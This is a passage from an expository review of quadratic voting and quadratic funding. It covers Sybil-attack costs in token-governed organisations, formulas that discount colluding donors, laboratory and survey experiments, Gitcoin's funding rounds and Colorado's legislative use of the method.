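The study estimates what such an attack would cost in five organisations whose token holders vote on how to run them. For each organisation's ten most recent completed votes as of April 2026, it calculates how many votes the participants would have had under the square-root rule. It then finds the budget an attacker would need to match that total, using token prices and transaction fees from the time. The table gives the average for each organisation.

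| Organisation | Cost when each token is one vote | Cost under the square-root rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

An attacker who kept the $74,900 in one Uniswap wallet would have only 1/259 of the votes needed, so nearly all the advantage comes from splitting the money across many wallets.

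These calculations are for a hypothetical rule and do not describe real attacks. They assume that nobody else responds, though the study acknowledges that a visible attack might bring out more voters. They also assume that honest holders keep their tokens in their existing wallets. If everyone split their tokens as the attacker does, votes would again be proportional to tokens, the attacker would need about as many tokens as everyone else combined, and the only effect of the square-root rule would be higher fees.

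Raising the fee for a wallet helps only a little, because the number of votes an attacker can buy falls with the square root of the fee. Doubling the fee reduces the attacker's votes by 29%. Multiplying it by 100 would raise the cost of the Uniswap attack tenfold, to about $750,000, but honest voters would have to pay the higher fee too. An organiser could charge more for each additional wallet a person owns, but would first have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

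The study therefore recommends combining the square-root rule with other checks. One option is to require a second majority in which each token counts as one vote. An attacker would then need as much money as without the square-root rule, but large holders would regain the power to block proposals. Another option is to require support from a minimum number of people with verified identities.

### Identity checks and secret ballots

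Quadratic voting and quadratic funding both need a reliable way to stop people from registering twice. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest propose that voters in public elections show identity documents at a polling place. They would allow online voting only for lower-stakes surveys, where an email address might be enough to establish who can take part.

Online systems can try to give each person a single credential without checking official documents. Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID examines people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport collects evidence from their other accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* describes a conflict among protecting privacy, including everyone and resisting fraud. Credentials are also for sale, so they deter an attacker only if buying enough of them costs more than the attack would earn.

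This is hard to guarantee in quadratic funding, because the profit rises with the size of the gifts but the price of a credential does not. If false credentials cost $20 each, the fraudster in the example with an α of 0.1 spends $400 on 20 of them. She recovers this once each account gives about $10.53, and larger gifts bring her a profit. Limiting how much each account can give would help.

Identity checks do not prevent collusion between real people. Secret ballots can make it harder, because someone who pays another person to vote a certain way cannot check whether they did. Under majority voting, hiding which side each person chose is enough. Park and Rivest argue that quadratic voting must also hide how many votes each person bought, and that officials must not publish even an anonymous list of the amounts.

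In their example, one vote costs a cent. A coercer finds two people who already support his candidate but would spend little, and orders each to buy exactly $42.13 worth of votes. He looks for that unusual amount on the published list. If it doesn't appear twice, he knows someone disobeyed. Even if he reimburses both people, he pays $84.26 for about 130 votes that would have cost $168.52 if he had bought them alone.

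Officials should therefore reveal only the totals. In Park and Rivest's illustration, each voter pays in cash, receives a block of wax whose weight matches the number of votes, and drops it into one candidate's container. Officials melt the wax before weighing it, so nobody can recover the size of any one block. Encryption that lets officials add up votes without reading them can provide the same secrecy electronically.

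The totals can still reveal individual votes in a very small group. If two people vote on the same side and officials announce five votes and $13 in payments, one must have bought two votes and the other three. Officials cannot simply withhold the payment total, because voters need it to check their refunds.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent collusion among people who keep their promises out of friendship, loyalty or self-interest. The two opponents who agree to buy five votes each against the park do not need to check on each other, since each gains by following through. Park and Rivest do not try to solve collusion, but they warn that addressing it would be important in any high-stakes vote.

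Strict secrecy also weakens one of Weyl's defences against collusion, that the authorities would notice large or coordinated vote purchases. If nobody can see how many votes each person bought, investigators cannot find such purchases in the voting records and must depend on informers or other evidence.

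## Funding formulas that discount coordinated support

The top-up under quadratic funding is a sum over pairs of donors, so an organiser can reduce the amount for any pair who appear to act together. This leaves more of the sponsor's money for projects whose donors have fewer ties to each other. The organiser need not find out whether the two are friends, colleagues or one person with two accounts. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, argue that natural cooperation and planned collusion are mathematically indistinguishable, because both break the assumption that donors act alone.

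### Pairwise-bounded funding

Buterin proposed the first such rule in 2019, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. The plain formula adds 2 × √cᵢ × √cⱼ to a project for each pair of its donors. Buterin multiplies this amount by

k = M/(M + T)

where M is a dollar amount that the organiser chooses, and T is the sum of √cᵢ × √cⱼ over every project that both donors support. The more two people give in common, the larger T becomes and the smaller their k.

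A pair generates a total top-up of 2MT/(M + T) across all projects. This is always less than 2M, however much the two people give, whereas the plain formula has no limit. An organiser with a fixed pool can adjust M until the top-ups for all pairs add up to the pool.

Suppose Ana gives $10 each to a park and a library, and Ben gives $10 each to the park and a clinic. Carl and Dora both give $10 each to a workshop and a theatre. The plain formula adds $20 each to the park, the workshop and the theatre. Let M be $10. Ana and Ben have a T of $10, so their k is 1/2 and the park's top-up is $10. Carl and Dora have a T of $20, so their k is 1/3 and the top-up for each of their projects is $6.67. If Carl and Dora raise every gift to $1,000, the plain top-up for their two projects rises from $40 to $4,000, but the bounded one rises only from $13.33 to $19.90.

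The limit applies to each pair, so the total that conspirators can extract grows quickly with their number. A group of n people can extract almost n(n − 1)M, which is $20 for two people but $3,800 for 20. The organiser therefore still needs identity checks. Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts that are less certain to belong to a unique person.

The discount also reduces honest donors' incentive to give by more than the factor k alone would. An extra dollar from Ana increases T, which lowers k on everything she and Ben already share, so the dollar adds only k² times the top-up it would under the plain formula, or a quarter as much when k is 1/2. Donors may even do better by avoiding a project that their usual allies support. If Carl and Dora had given only to the workshop, it would have received $10 instead of $6.67.

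### Connection-oriented funding

Another approach sorts donors into groups. In the version that Gitcoin calls cluster matching, the formula adds together donations from people who support exactly the same projects before taking the square root. Four employees who each give $1 to their company's project then count as a single donor of $4, and the project receives $4 instead of $16.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found that neither this rule nor Buterin's met their definition of collusion resistance. In 2022 they combined the two ideas in connection-oriented funding, which lets a person belong to several groups and discounts ties between groups as well as within them. For each pair of groups, the organiser takes the square root of any gift whose donor belongs to the other group or shares any group with one of its members. The organiser then divides each donor's amount by the number of groups that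 donor belongs to, and adds up the results for each group. Twice the square root of the product of the two sums is added to the project's funding.

Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model*, the documentation for a voting tool that uses this formula, gives examples that also apply to funding. Three gifts of $4 bring a project $36 under the plain formula. If two of the donors share a group and the third shares a group with neither, the project receives $23.31. If one donor shares a group with each of the other two, it receives $18.

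*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller et al., 2025) proves that this formula guarantees a limit on coordinated support: if every member of a listed group gives x dollars to a project, the top-up grows no faster than the square root of x. Once gifts are large, a group that gives 100 times as much can therefore increase its top-up only about tenfold, compared with 100-fold under the plain formula. But Gitcoin's donors had so many groups in common that the formula took the extra square root of nearly every gift. Projects ended up with almost equal top-ups, and Gitcoin employees, grantees and the people running funding rounds worried that good projects no longer stood out. The designers removed the extra square root and gave up the guarantee.

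In the revised formula, each donor has a weight in every group they belong to, and these weights add up to 1. For each pair of groups g and h, the organiser considers only donors who belong to one group but not the other. Let A be the sum of gifts from donors in g but not h, each multiplied by the donor's weight in g, and let B be the same sum for donors in h but not g. The pair adds

2 × √(A × B)

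to the project's top-up. A pair of groups therefore adds nothing unless people on both sides of the divide support the project. If every person is a separate group, this is plain quadratic funding.

The organiser still has to decide what the groups are. Gitcoin first looked for public blockchain records of events attended and organisations joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. The designers then treated each project's donors as a group. A donor's weight in the group is the share of their giving that went to that project.

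In the example, Ana's weight is split equally between the park and library groups, and Ben's between the park and clinic groups. For the park's top-up, the only pair of groups that counts is the library and clinic groups. Ana's $10 gift contributes $5 through the library group and Ben's contributes $5 through the clinic group, so the top-up is 2 × √(5 × 5), or $10. Carl and Dora belong to exactly the same groups, so their projects get no top-up.

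| | Park | Workshop | Theatre | Park's share of a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadratic funding | $20 | $20 | $20 | 33% |
| Pairwise-bounded, M = $10 | $10 | $6.67 | $6.67 | 43% |
| Connection-oriented, projects as groups | $10 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

When a formula treats each project's donors as a group, someone who gives to only one project adds nothing to its match. Two donors also generate no match between them if one supports every project the other supports.

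The designers had previously tried grouping donors by their exact list of projects, but colluding donors could avoid being grouped together by each adding a tiny gift to a different project. The weights make this tactic less effective. If Carl and Dora each give $1,000 to the workshop and $10 to different second projects, the workshop's top-up is $19.80, compared with $2,000 under the earlier method.

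Under the published formula, however, they can increase this tenfold by dividing the $10 among more projects. If each gives $1 to each of ten projects that the other does not support, there are 100 pairs of groups that separate them, and the workshop gets $198. The formula also has no fixed limit like Buterin's. If each gives $1,000 to the workshop and $1,000 to a different second project, the workshop gets $1,000, while the pairwise formula with an M of $10 would pay less than $20.

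### Which donors each rule suits

Plain quadratic funding gives projects too much money when donors care about one another. Miller and colleagues add an example of how this harms other projects when the pool is limited. Two people each benefit from one project, and a third person benefits by the same amount from another, so the first project should get more money. But if many onlookers care about the third person and give on that person's behalf, the second project gets more, and its share approaches the entire pool as the number of onlookers grows.

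Miller and colleagues simulated 25 people in five groups of five, with one project and no limit on the sponsor's money. Each person valued F dollars of funding at β × ln(F + 1) dollars, with β between 0 and 1. Sympathy, the total weight each person gave to everyone else's benefit, ranged from 0.1 to 2, where 1 means caring as much about all the others combined as about oneself. In some simulations people cared about everyone equally, and in others only about their own group. They computed equilibria for 50 sets of values at each setting. They report that connection-oriented funding produced more net benefit than plain quadratic funding at every level of sympathy they tested, even when the groups poorly predicted who cared about whom.

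This result is hard to reconcile with the published formulas when sympathy is weak. When nobody belongs to more than one group, connection-oriented funding gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of the group totals. Each group counts as one donor, so its members can free-ride on one another. The table shows the net benefit under both formulas, as a share of the maximum, for 25 identical people with a β of 0.5 in the equilibrium where people give.

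| Total weight on others' benefits | Plain quadratic funding | Connection-oriented funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% |
| 1 | 81% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 93% |
| 4 | Below zero | 100% |

Connection-oriented funding does better only when the weight is above about 1. Differences between people help it somewhat, because the keenest member of each group gives the most. But if the average β is 0.5 and the weight is 0.1, it cannot exceed about 84% of the maximum. Miller and colleagues conclude that their formula does at least as well in the setting for which quadratic funding was designed, but they did not simulate purely selfish donors, for whom the plain formula is exactly efficient.

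In the last row, if people care only about their own group, each person values a dollar of benefit to any of the other four members as much as a dollar of their own. The group then acts like one person, so counting it as one donor is exactly right. The plain formula is therefore best for isolated, selfish donors, and connection-oriented funding is best for groups that act as one, provided the organiser has identified them correctly. Pairwise-bounded funding has not been proven efficient in either case. Its advantage is that it limits how much each pair of donors can extract, which matters most to a sponsor who fears losing a lot to a few colluding donors.

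### The evidence from Gitcoin

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who helped manage Gitcoin's funding rounds. Six said that plain quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest. One explained that donors had no time to read every project's description, so they gave to projects whose names they remembered. That volunteer also thought the problem corrected itself over time, because well-advertised projects lost support if they failed to deliver.

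All eight thought that connection-oriented funding distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the whole community. But half worried that it reduced the incentive to take part, because under the plain formula a $1 gift might attract $100, which excited donors and encouraged projects to advertise. Two managers expected the new formula to increase engagement because it gave people a reason to support several projects.

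The researchers interviewed volunteers because employees might defend Gitcoin, and donors and grantees might prefer whichever formula paid their own projects more. So they did not interview the people most likely to lose money. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the revised formula.

Between late 2023 and the study, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Managers used connection-oriented funding, or a blend of it with the plain formula, in 32 rounds that distributed about $4 million. Those rounds made up 84% of the total by number and about 89% by money, which matches the 89% adoption rate in the study's abstract. Gitcoin employees helped run many rounds, so these figures do not show what independent managers would have chosen. In Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024), the organization's data lead says "we shifted almost all of our rounds"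 to the new formula. The article also claims an improvement of about 50% in how rounds allocate money, but does not define the measure.

*GG19 Program Round Results* reports that in late 2023 the new formula shifted $175,000 between projects in three rounds with pools of $200,000 each, and cut the match of the most suspicious projects by up to 85%. But nobody knows how much each project was worth to the people it served, so we cannot tell whether the money did more good under the new formula.

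In *Q.E.D. Program Update Two*, Joel Miller tried to get around this by recalculating a vote on which funding rounds Gitcoin should support most. He treated the donations that each round later attracted, adjusted for the size of its pool, as the right answer. The plain formula's distance from that answer was 0.44, compared with about 0.42 for both the pairwise and connection-oriented formulas. Cluster matching came closest, at 0.38, but Miller acknowledged that voters could easily manipulate this formula if they knew about it in advance. The test covered only one vote, and later donations are themselves partly a measure of popularity.

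### The cost to honest communities

These formulas reduce the influence of people who independently reach the same view as well as those who collude. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal gave the example of people who care about climate change and always support the same projects. Buterin agreed that his rule penalises genuinely strong preferences more than the plain formula does, but replied that close-knit groups need the match less because they can already raise money through social pressure or taxes. This argument is good for a town or a company, but weaker for scattered strangers who share only a concern and cannot make one another contribute.

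*GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes a similar complaint from a 2024 round. One project drew most of its supporters from outside the Ethereum blockchain community, and its organiser calculated that it ranked 271st out of 274 in matching funds per dollar donated. More than 80% of its donors had passed the identity check, and a Gitcoin representative suggested that the low match was probably due to a lack of diversity in the projects they supported. Another project reported receiving a smaller match for about 650 contributions worth $1,600 than a third project received for about 90 contributions worth $200. That comparison is harder to interpret, because Gitcoin also excluded 42% of wallets in the round as probable fakes.

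Donors can also respond by hiding their ties. In *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*, Miller acknowledged that declaring group membership could reduce a donor's influence under the 2022 formula. He planned to change the formula so that declaring more ties always helped, though this would probably sacrifice some of its mathematical properties. When donations define the groups, donors can change their apparent ties by giving differently. Gitcoin advises projects to encourage their donors to support several other projects, and colluding donors would do the same to disguise their coordination.

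Gitcoin recommends the formula for large, diverse communities and advises against it for tight-knit ones. It warns that new projects and those with a narrow following may struggle under it. The managers of one climate round averaged the results of the plain and connection-oriented formulas, giving each equal weight. According to Gitcoin, they had found that the discount discouraged well-marketed projects, while the plain formula put smaller communities at a disadvantage.

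### Discounted votes

Miller and colleagues extend their method to quadratic voting with credits. An option's votes are the sum of the square roots of the credits spent on it. If those credits were donations to a project, the project would receive the square of that sum under standard quadratic funding. An organiser can therefore treat the credits as donations, calculate each option's connection-oriented funding, and use its square root as the vote total. Miller and colleagues do not test this rule or prove anything about the decisions it would produce.

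Lexicon gives an example with five voters. Three spend four credits each on option 1 and one credit each on option 2, and the other two spend two credits each on option 2. Under ordinary quadratic voting, option 1 wins by 6 votes to 5.83. If the first three work together and the organiser counts them as a group, option 2 wins by 4.56 to 3.46.

This is an improvement if the colleagues agreed to exaggerate their support for option 1. But if they voted independently and votes were proportional to value, option 1 was worth more in total, and the discount made the wrong option win because three of option 1's supporters shared an employer.

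## What controlled experiments have found

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on quadratic voting. In the first, participants have a stake in the result, so the experimenter can check whether the group chose the efficient option. In the second, survey respondents express opinions on a quadratic ballot, and the researcher checks whether it captures strength of feeling better than a rating scale.

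### Voting for money in small groups

*One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) is the main laboratory comparison of quadratic voting with majority voting. Goeree and Zhang derived the squared price independently of Weyl, by working out what the 1979 schemes would charge in a very large group.

In one experiment, 250 people recruited at two Zürich universities voted in ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In each round, a computer assigned every participant a stake and one of two options to prefer, with each option equally likely. The stake was 10 points three-quarters of the time and 70 points otherwise. Participants gained their stake if their option won and lost it otherwise. Under quadratic voting, they could buy up to ten votes at a price proportional to the square of the number bought, and each received the average of what the others paid. Every group used both quadratic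 and majority voting for 20 rounds, then chose one of the two for another 20.

These stakes are hard on majority voting. When a large population is evenly divided, majority voting captures only part of the gain that ideal decisions would bring over a coin toss. That fraction is

E|u| / √E(u²)

where u is a participant's stake and E stands for the average. Here E|u| is 25 and √E(u²) is about 36, so the fraction is 69%. On Lalley and Weyl's measure, where a coin toss has an expected inefficiency of 50%, majority voting would score about 15%. It already scores about 14% in groups of eleven, so a group small enough for a laboratory can stand in for a much larger one.

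The table covers the groups that chose quadratic voting for the last 20 rounds. It compares their results with what majority voting would have achieved given the same stakes if nobody had made a mistake.

| Group size and price of v votes | Inefficiency, quadratic voting | Inefficiency, majority voting | Average votes at low and high stakes | Votes predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 2v²/3 points | 3.5% | 10.7% | 1.6 and 4.4 | 1 and 5 |
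| 11 people, 2v²/3 points | 5.5% | 14.4% | 1.7 and 5.2 | 1 and 5 |
| 11 people, v²/3 points | 7.6% | 14.5% | 2.3 and 5.8 | 1 and 7 |

Quadratic voting cut the inefficiency by about half to two-thirds, though theory predicted almost none would remain. It did better than the other rule in rounds 11 to 20, when every group was using both, so its advantage does not depend on which groups chose it.

Quadratic voting's gain over majority voting came from rounds in which the majority had less at stake in total than the minority. Majority voting always gets these rounds wrong, while quadratic voting got about a quarter of them wrong, weighted by what was at stake. Quadratic voting also overturned some majorities that were right, but these errors came to less than 5% on the same measure.

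### Votes rose with stakes, but not in proportion

High-stakes participants had seven times as much at stake as the others but bought only about two and a half to three times as many votes. In theory, spending should rise with the square of the stake. People would buy about this many votes if they instead spent a fixed fraction of their stake, because spending seven times as much buys √7, or about 2.65, times as many votes. At the higher price, Goeree and Zhang found that both types did spend about the same fraction.

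Votes therefore rose roughly with the square root of value, as they would under a cubic price, and this favours the side with more people. For example, in a group of eleven, one high-stakes and three low-stakes participants might face seven low-stakes participants. The first side has 100 points at stake and the second has 70, but at the average purchases in the last row of the table, the second side wins by 16.0 votes to 12.6.

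A larger population would not remove this error. If people kept spending a fixed fraction of their stakes, a minority with seven times as much at stake per person would lose whenever opponents outnumbered it by more than 2.65 to one, even though it should win at any ratio below seven to one. When the sides are evenly divided, the expected inefficiency would still be modest. With the laboratory's stakes, it would be about 3% in a large population, compared with 15% under majority voting.

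Most of the efficiency loss in the experiment came from people with the same stake buying different numbers of votes. Goeree and Zhang calculate that if everyone had bought the average number for their stake, inefficiency would have been zero in groups of three and at most 2% in groups of eleven.

Participants also responded to the price of votes differently than theory predicts. In groups of eleven, halving the price should have led only high-stakes participants to buy more votes, but low-stakes participants bought about 35% more and high-stakes participants about 11% more. Goeree and Zhang fit the data well with a model in which people make random errors and overestimate the chance that their votes will matter. In the model, people exaggerate small chances the most, which encourages small purchases more than large ones.

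Theory predicted that both low-stakes and high-stakes participants would earn more under quadratic voting. Low-stakes participants did in every version of the experiment. High-stakes participants earned more in groups of three, but in groups of eleven they earned about the same at the lower price and less at the higher one.

Eighteen of the 20 larger groups chose quadratic voting for the final rounds, but only four of the ten smaller ones did. Only about 60% of the members of larger groups voted for it, but 90% of those groups adopted it because each group decided by majority vote. Some participants liked having more influence and receiving refunds. Others objected that people could buy no votes and still collect a refund, which was easier to notice in a group of three.

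Because the two options were equally attractive on average in every round, the experiment does not test the case where one side is clearly ahead. In that case, Lalley and Weyl's equilibrium depends on rare extremists and tiny vote purchases. Participants also knew exactly what each result was worth to them and had dozens of rounds to practise, advantages that voters on a real proposal usually lack.

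Other mechanisms have had mixed results in the laboratory. Goeree and Zhang cite experiments in which VCG did worse than majority voting because the organiser had to discard the payments, and others in which participants did not report their true values. Groves and Ledyard's 1977 mechanism, which returns all the money, achieved fairly high efficiency.

### When one participant knows more

Liang (2021), in *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, tested a situation where theory favours majority voting. Groups of three people recruited online decided whether to audit an official. One member played the official and the other two played taxpayers. An audit cost each of them 2 points. Half the time the official had a chance to steal, and only the official knew when. If there was no audit in those cases, the official gained 6 points and each taxpayer lost 8.

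Under majority voting, the taxpayers should always order an audit, and the group loses 6 points a round as a result. Under quadratic voting, the official should buy votes against the audit only when there is something to steal, but the taxpayers cannot tell when to spend more. The group would then audit the official in about a quarter of the rounds that call for an audit and 91% of the rounds that do not, losing an average of 7.3 points.

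In the experiment, groups lost about 6.2 points a round under quadratic voting and 6.3 under majority voting, a difference that was not statistically significant. When officials could steal, the groups audited them 54% of the time, twice the predicted rate.

This is weak evidence that quadratic voting copes well with hidden information. Officials with nothing to steal bought votes for an audit that could only cost them money in 35 of 99 cases, and officials who could steal did so in 10 of 101. Liang suggests that participants were either altruistic or making mistakes. Mistakes alone could have helped, because deciding by coin toss would have cost only 5.5 points a round. Liang's estimate of the weight participants gave to one another's earnings was indistinguishable from zero.

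The sample was also small. In *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects*, Liang (2020) planned for 14 groups in this game, but only nine finished. Six of those nine chose majority voting for the final rounds.

### Storable votes and four California propositions

Storable votes are a simpler way to let people express how strongly they feel. Each voter gets a fixed number of votes to spread over several decisions, and each extra vote on one issue always leaves one fewer vote for the others. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found that laboratory participants cast more votes when they had more at stake, though not in the numbers predicted by equilibrium theory. The decisions were still almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

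Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared storable votes with a form of quadratic voting, using people's own political views instead of assigned stakes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four proposals then being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. About half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposal, and the rest used the quadratic ballot. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of each proposal that passed.

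The quadratic ballot showed no prices. Participants chose one of four kinds of vote, and those who chose stronger votes got fewer of them. The last column gives the strength each vote would have if someone split four credits equally among their votes and the price of each vote was the square of its strength.

| Number of votes chosen | Strength of each vote | Strength with four credits at the squared price |
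|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both systems gave the same results as majority voting on all four proposals. The result on the immigration proposal came closest to changing. In the quadratic group, the proposal lost by 136 people to 130, and by 124.6 to 124.4 once the researchers counted the strength of the votes.

To learn more from these few decisions, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each sample. They counted a decision as efficient if the side with more importance points won. When simulated voters behaved as the real participants had, quadratic voting recovered 64% of the gain that majority voting missed, and the bonus vote recovered 29%. But the two samples differed by chance, and majority voting already did very well in the quadratic sample, so quadratic voting had less room to improve on it.

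A fairer comparison pools both samples and simulates how people would vote under each system, averaging over several assumptions about their behaviour.

| | Majority voting | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency | 5.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one vote | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those in which total welfare fell | None | 14% | 13% |

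The differences in inefficiency are not statistically significant. Quadratic voting let minorities win more often, but many of the extra wins brought only small gains. On this evidence, a single bonus vote offers much of the benefit with a simpler ballot.

Casella and Sanchez's participants concentrated their votes too much. Given their importance points, 24% should have chosen the single strongest vote, but 40% did. Quadratic voting therefore worked better in the simulations when Casella and Sanchez added ordinary votes that people had to cast on every issue. Goeree and Zhang found the opposite error: people distinguished too little between high and low stakes. The tasks differ too much to say why the errors differed. Goeree and Zhang's participants spent money on a single decision, while Casella and Sanchez's chose among kinds of vote for four issues. In both studies, votes rose with intensity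 but not in proportion to it.

The importance points are also an imperfect standard. Everyone had 100 to allocate, so the measure treats all participants as having the same total stake and can't test the main objection to equal credit budgets. Participants were not rewarded for allocating the points honestly. They also allocated them just before voting, so a wish to appear consistent could have made their votes look more accurate.

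### The missing tests of quadratic funding

Few, if any, laboratory tests of quadratic funding have been published. Buterin and colleagues called for experiments when they proposed the mechanism in 2018. A student poster by Robinson and Isaac, *Market Provisioning Better Public Goods*, describes a planned test in which participants would try ordinary crowdfunding, dominant assurance contracts, quadratic funding, and a combination in which quadratic funding selects a project and an assurance contract pays for it. The poster reports laboratory results only for the assurance contracts, where offering people a bonus if a project missed its target raised the success rate from 30% to 67%.

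The gap matters because the efficiency proof assumes that donors know one another's values. In a laboratory, an experimenter could assign those values, reveal them to only some groups, and measure how far each group's funding departs from the efficient amount. Real funding rounds don't allow this comparison because nobody knows the donors' values.

### Quadratic ballots as opinion surveys

Survey researchers usually measure opinions with a Likert scale, on which people choose among answers such as "somewhat in favour" and "very strongly in favour". A respondent can claim to feel very strongly about every issue. A quadratic ballot gives people a fixed number of credits, so they have to choose which issues matter most to them.

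Survey respondents are not deciding anything, so an extra vote has no chance of changing a result, and a purely selfish respondent would have no reason to answer one way rather than another. In Lalley and Weyl's theorem, people choose how many votes to buy based on that chance. These studies can therefore test whether a quadratic ballot captures how strongly people feel, but not whether the equilibrium exists or leads to efficient decisions.

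Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned members of a US survey panel to answer using a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, or the scale followed by the ballot. About 3,200 people finished, split almost equally among the three groups, and gave their views on ten policies, including gun background checks, abortion and the minimum wage.

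On the Likert scale, many answers clustered at the extremes. Quadratic votes looked more like a bell curve, and on eight of the ten issues they were more evenly spread around the average. Quarfoot and colleagues describe this as moderation, but the budget alone could produce much of it. Someone who felt equally strongly about all ten issues could cast only three whole votes on each, although the scale runs to ten. The change in shape therefore does not prove that people's views were milder than the Likert scale suggested.

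People using the quadratic ballot also spent longer voting, an average of 132 seconds compared with 102 on the Likert scale, and revised their answers five times instead of once. This suggests they took more care, though people also need extra time and revisions to keep within a budget. Quarfoot and colleagues conclude that the ballot gives a clearer picture of the people who feel most strongly.

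Cheng and colleagues, in *"I can show what I really like."* (2021), compared survey answers about social causes with participants' donations to charities. Answers on a quadratic ballot with enough credits matched the donations more closely than answers on a Likert scale did. Donating costs money, so donations are a more demanding standard than another survey question, though they also reflect what people think of a particular charity.

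In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned US respondents to a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by questions about how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic ballot. The quadratic ballot and the scale with follow-up questions were both better than the plain scale at identifying people who cared enough about an issue to act on their opinion. Some of the benefit attributed to quadratic ballots may therefore come simply from asking about intensity, which a survey can do without credits or prices.

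Quadratic ballots could still have an advantage on divisive issues, where people may repeat their party's position without caring much about it. People can say an issue is important without giving anything up, but spending credits on it leaves fewer for everything else.

### How well people understood the price

The experiments provide little direct evidence that people understand a squared price. In Goeree and Zhang's study, participants bought votes for the wrong option only 1.2% of the time by the second half of the first part. They knew which side they were supporting, but this doesn't show that they knew how many votes to buy. Liang's participants all had to pass a comprehension test, with unlimited retakes, and many still made choices that could only lose them money.

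Quarfoot and colleagues showed respondents a 90-second introduction and used software to deduct the cost of each vote from their credits, so respondents didn't have to do the arithmetic. About 65% of those assigned to the quadratic ballot finished the survey, compared with 68% for the Likert scale, so the unfamiliar format drove few people away. However, completion rates don't measure whether respondents knew how to spend their credits well.

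Longer ballots are harder because every vote leaves fewer credits for the other options. *Organize, Then Vote* (2025) tested ballots with 6 and 24 options, and an interface that asked people to sort the options before buying any votes. People who sorted first spent more time on each option. The researchers also observed them putting less effort into operating the ballot and more into deciding what they wanted.

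## What real votes and funding rounds have shown

In a real vote or funding round, unlike in the laboratory, nobody knows what each outcome is worth to each person, so nobody can measure efficiency directly. The records do show how people spent their credits or money and what organisers did with the results.

### Colorado's ranking of spending bills

Each spring, Colorado's legislature has more bills that need money than it can pay for. By the start of April 2019, more than 100 such bills were waiting, according to The Colorado Sun. They would have cost over $120 million, but the budget set aside $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had voted for 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, said this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes. After a mutual friend introduced Hansen to Weyl, the House Democrats tried quadratic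 voting.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that 41 Democrats each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills and voted anonymously on a computer. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, with 60 votes. Nobody spent all 100 tokens on one bill, and many members spread theirs thinly. Hansen said members cast some extra votes for the bills they wanted most, but did not put everything into their own.

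Democrats used the ranking to guide spending but did not follow it strictly. They funded more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. Leaders also paid for some bills that had ranked low, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two of the session's most significant proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also received few votes. Hansen believed that members expected these to go ahead wherever they ranked, and saved their tokens for bills that were in doubt. This fits the theory of credit budgets, in which votes depend on a bill's value multiplied by the chance that an extra vote matters. A low total therefore does not show that members cared little about a bill.

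The closest thing to a comparison comes from Senate Democrats. They considered quadratic voting but worried about computer glitches, so each member ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart in the Senate, thought ranking was simpler and produced a similar outcome. But the two chambers had different members, and House members may not have known the Senate's bills well, so a difference between the two lists could not be attributed to the voting rule alone. Hansen said many of the bills would "undoubtedly" have received money under any procedure.

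RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, a history by the foundation that helped run the votes, describes how the practice spread. In 2020, working groups in the executive branch used quadratic voting to set their yearly goals. A task force on behavioural health voted on 19 proposals and strongly supported one, a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt the results of some other votes, which disappointed participants. In 2021, the Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting to rank more than 80 bills competing for $50 million, and in 2022 the Senate Republicans held their own poll.

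### A court rules against the secret ballot

Legislators disagreed about how much these polls mattered. House Speaker Julie McCluskie called the results "not binding" and a "single data point" in *Colorado lawmakers might keep using secret ballot system* (2023), a report by the Colorado public radio station KUNC. Former state senator Kerry Donovan blamed the poll for killing her bill to improve wildfire investigations. The Senate had passed it unanimously, but it never got a public hearing in the House. Donovan thought it would have become law if it had ranked higher. Legislators refused KUNC's requests for the results going back to 2019, so nobody outside the legislature could check how members had voted.

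The Public Trust Institute, a conservative non-profit, sued in July 2023. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023) describes a system that still gave each Democrat 100 credits. The legislators argued in court that the poll was not a meeting, because each member voted alone. They also argued that it was not a secret ballot in the legal sense, because every bill still had to go through public hearings and votes.

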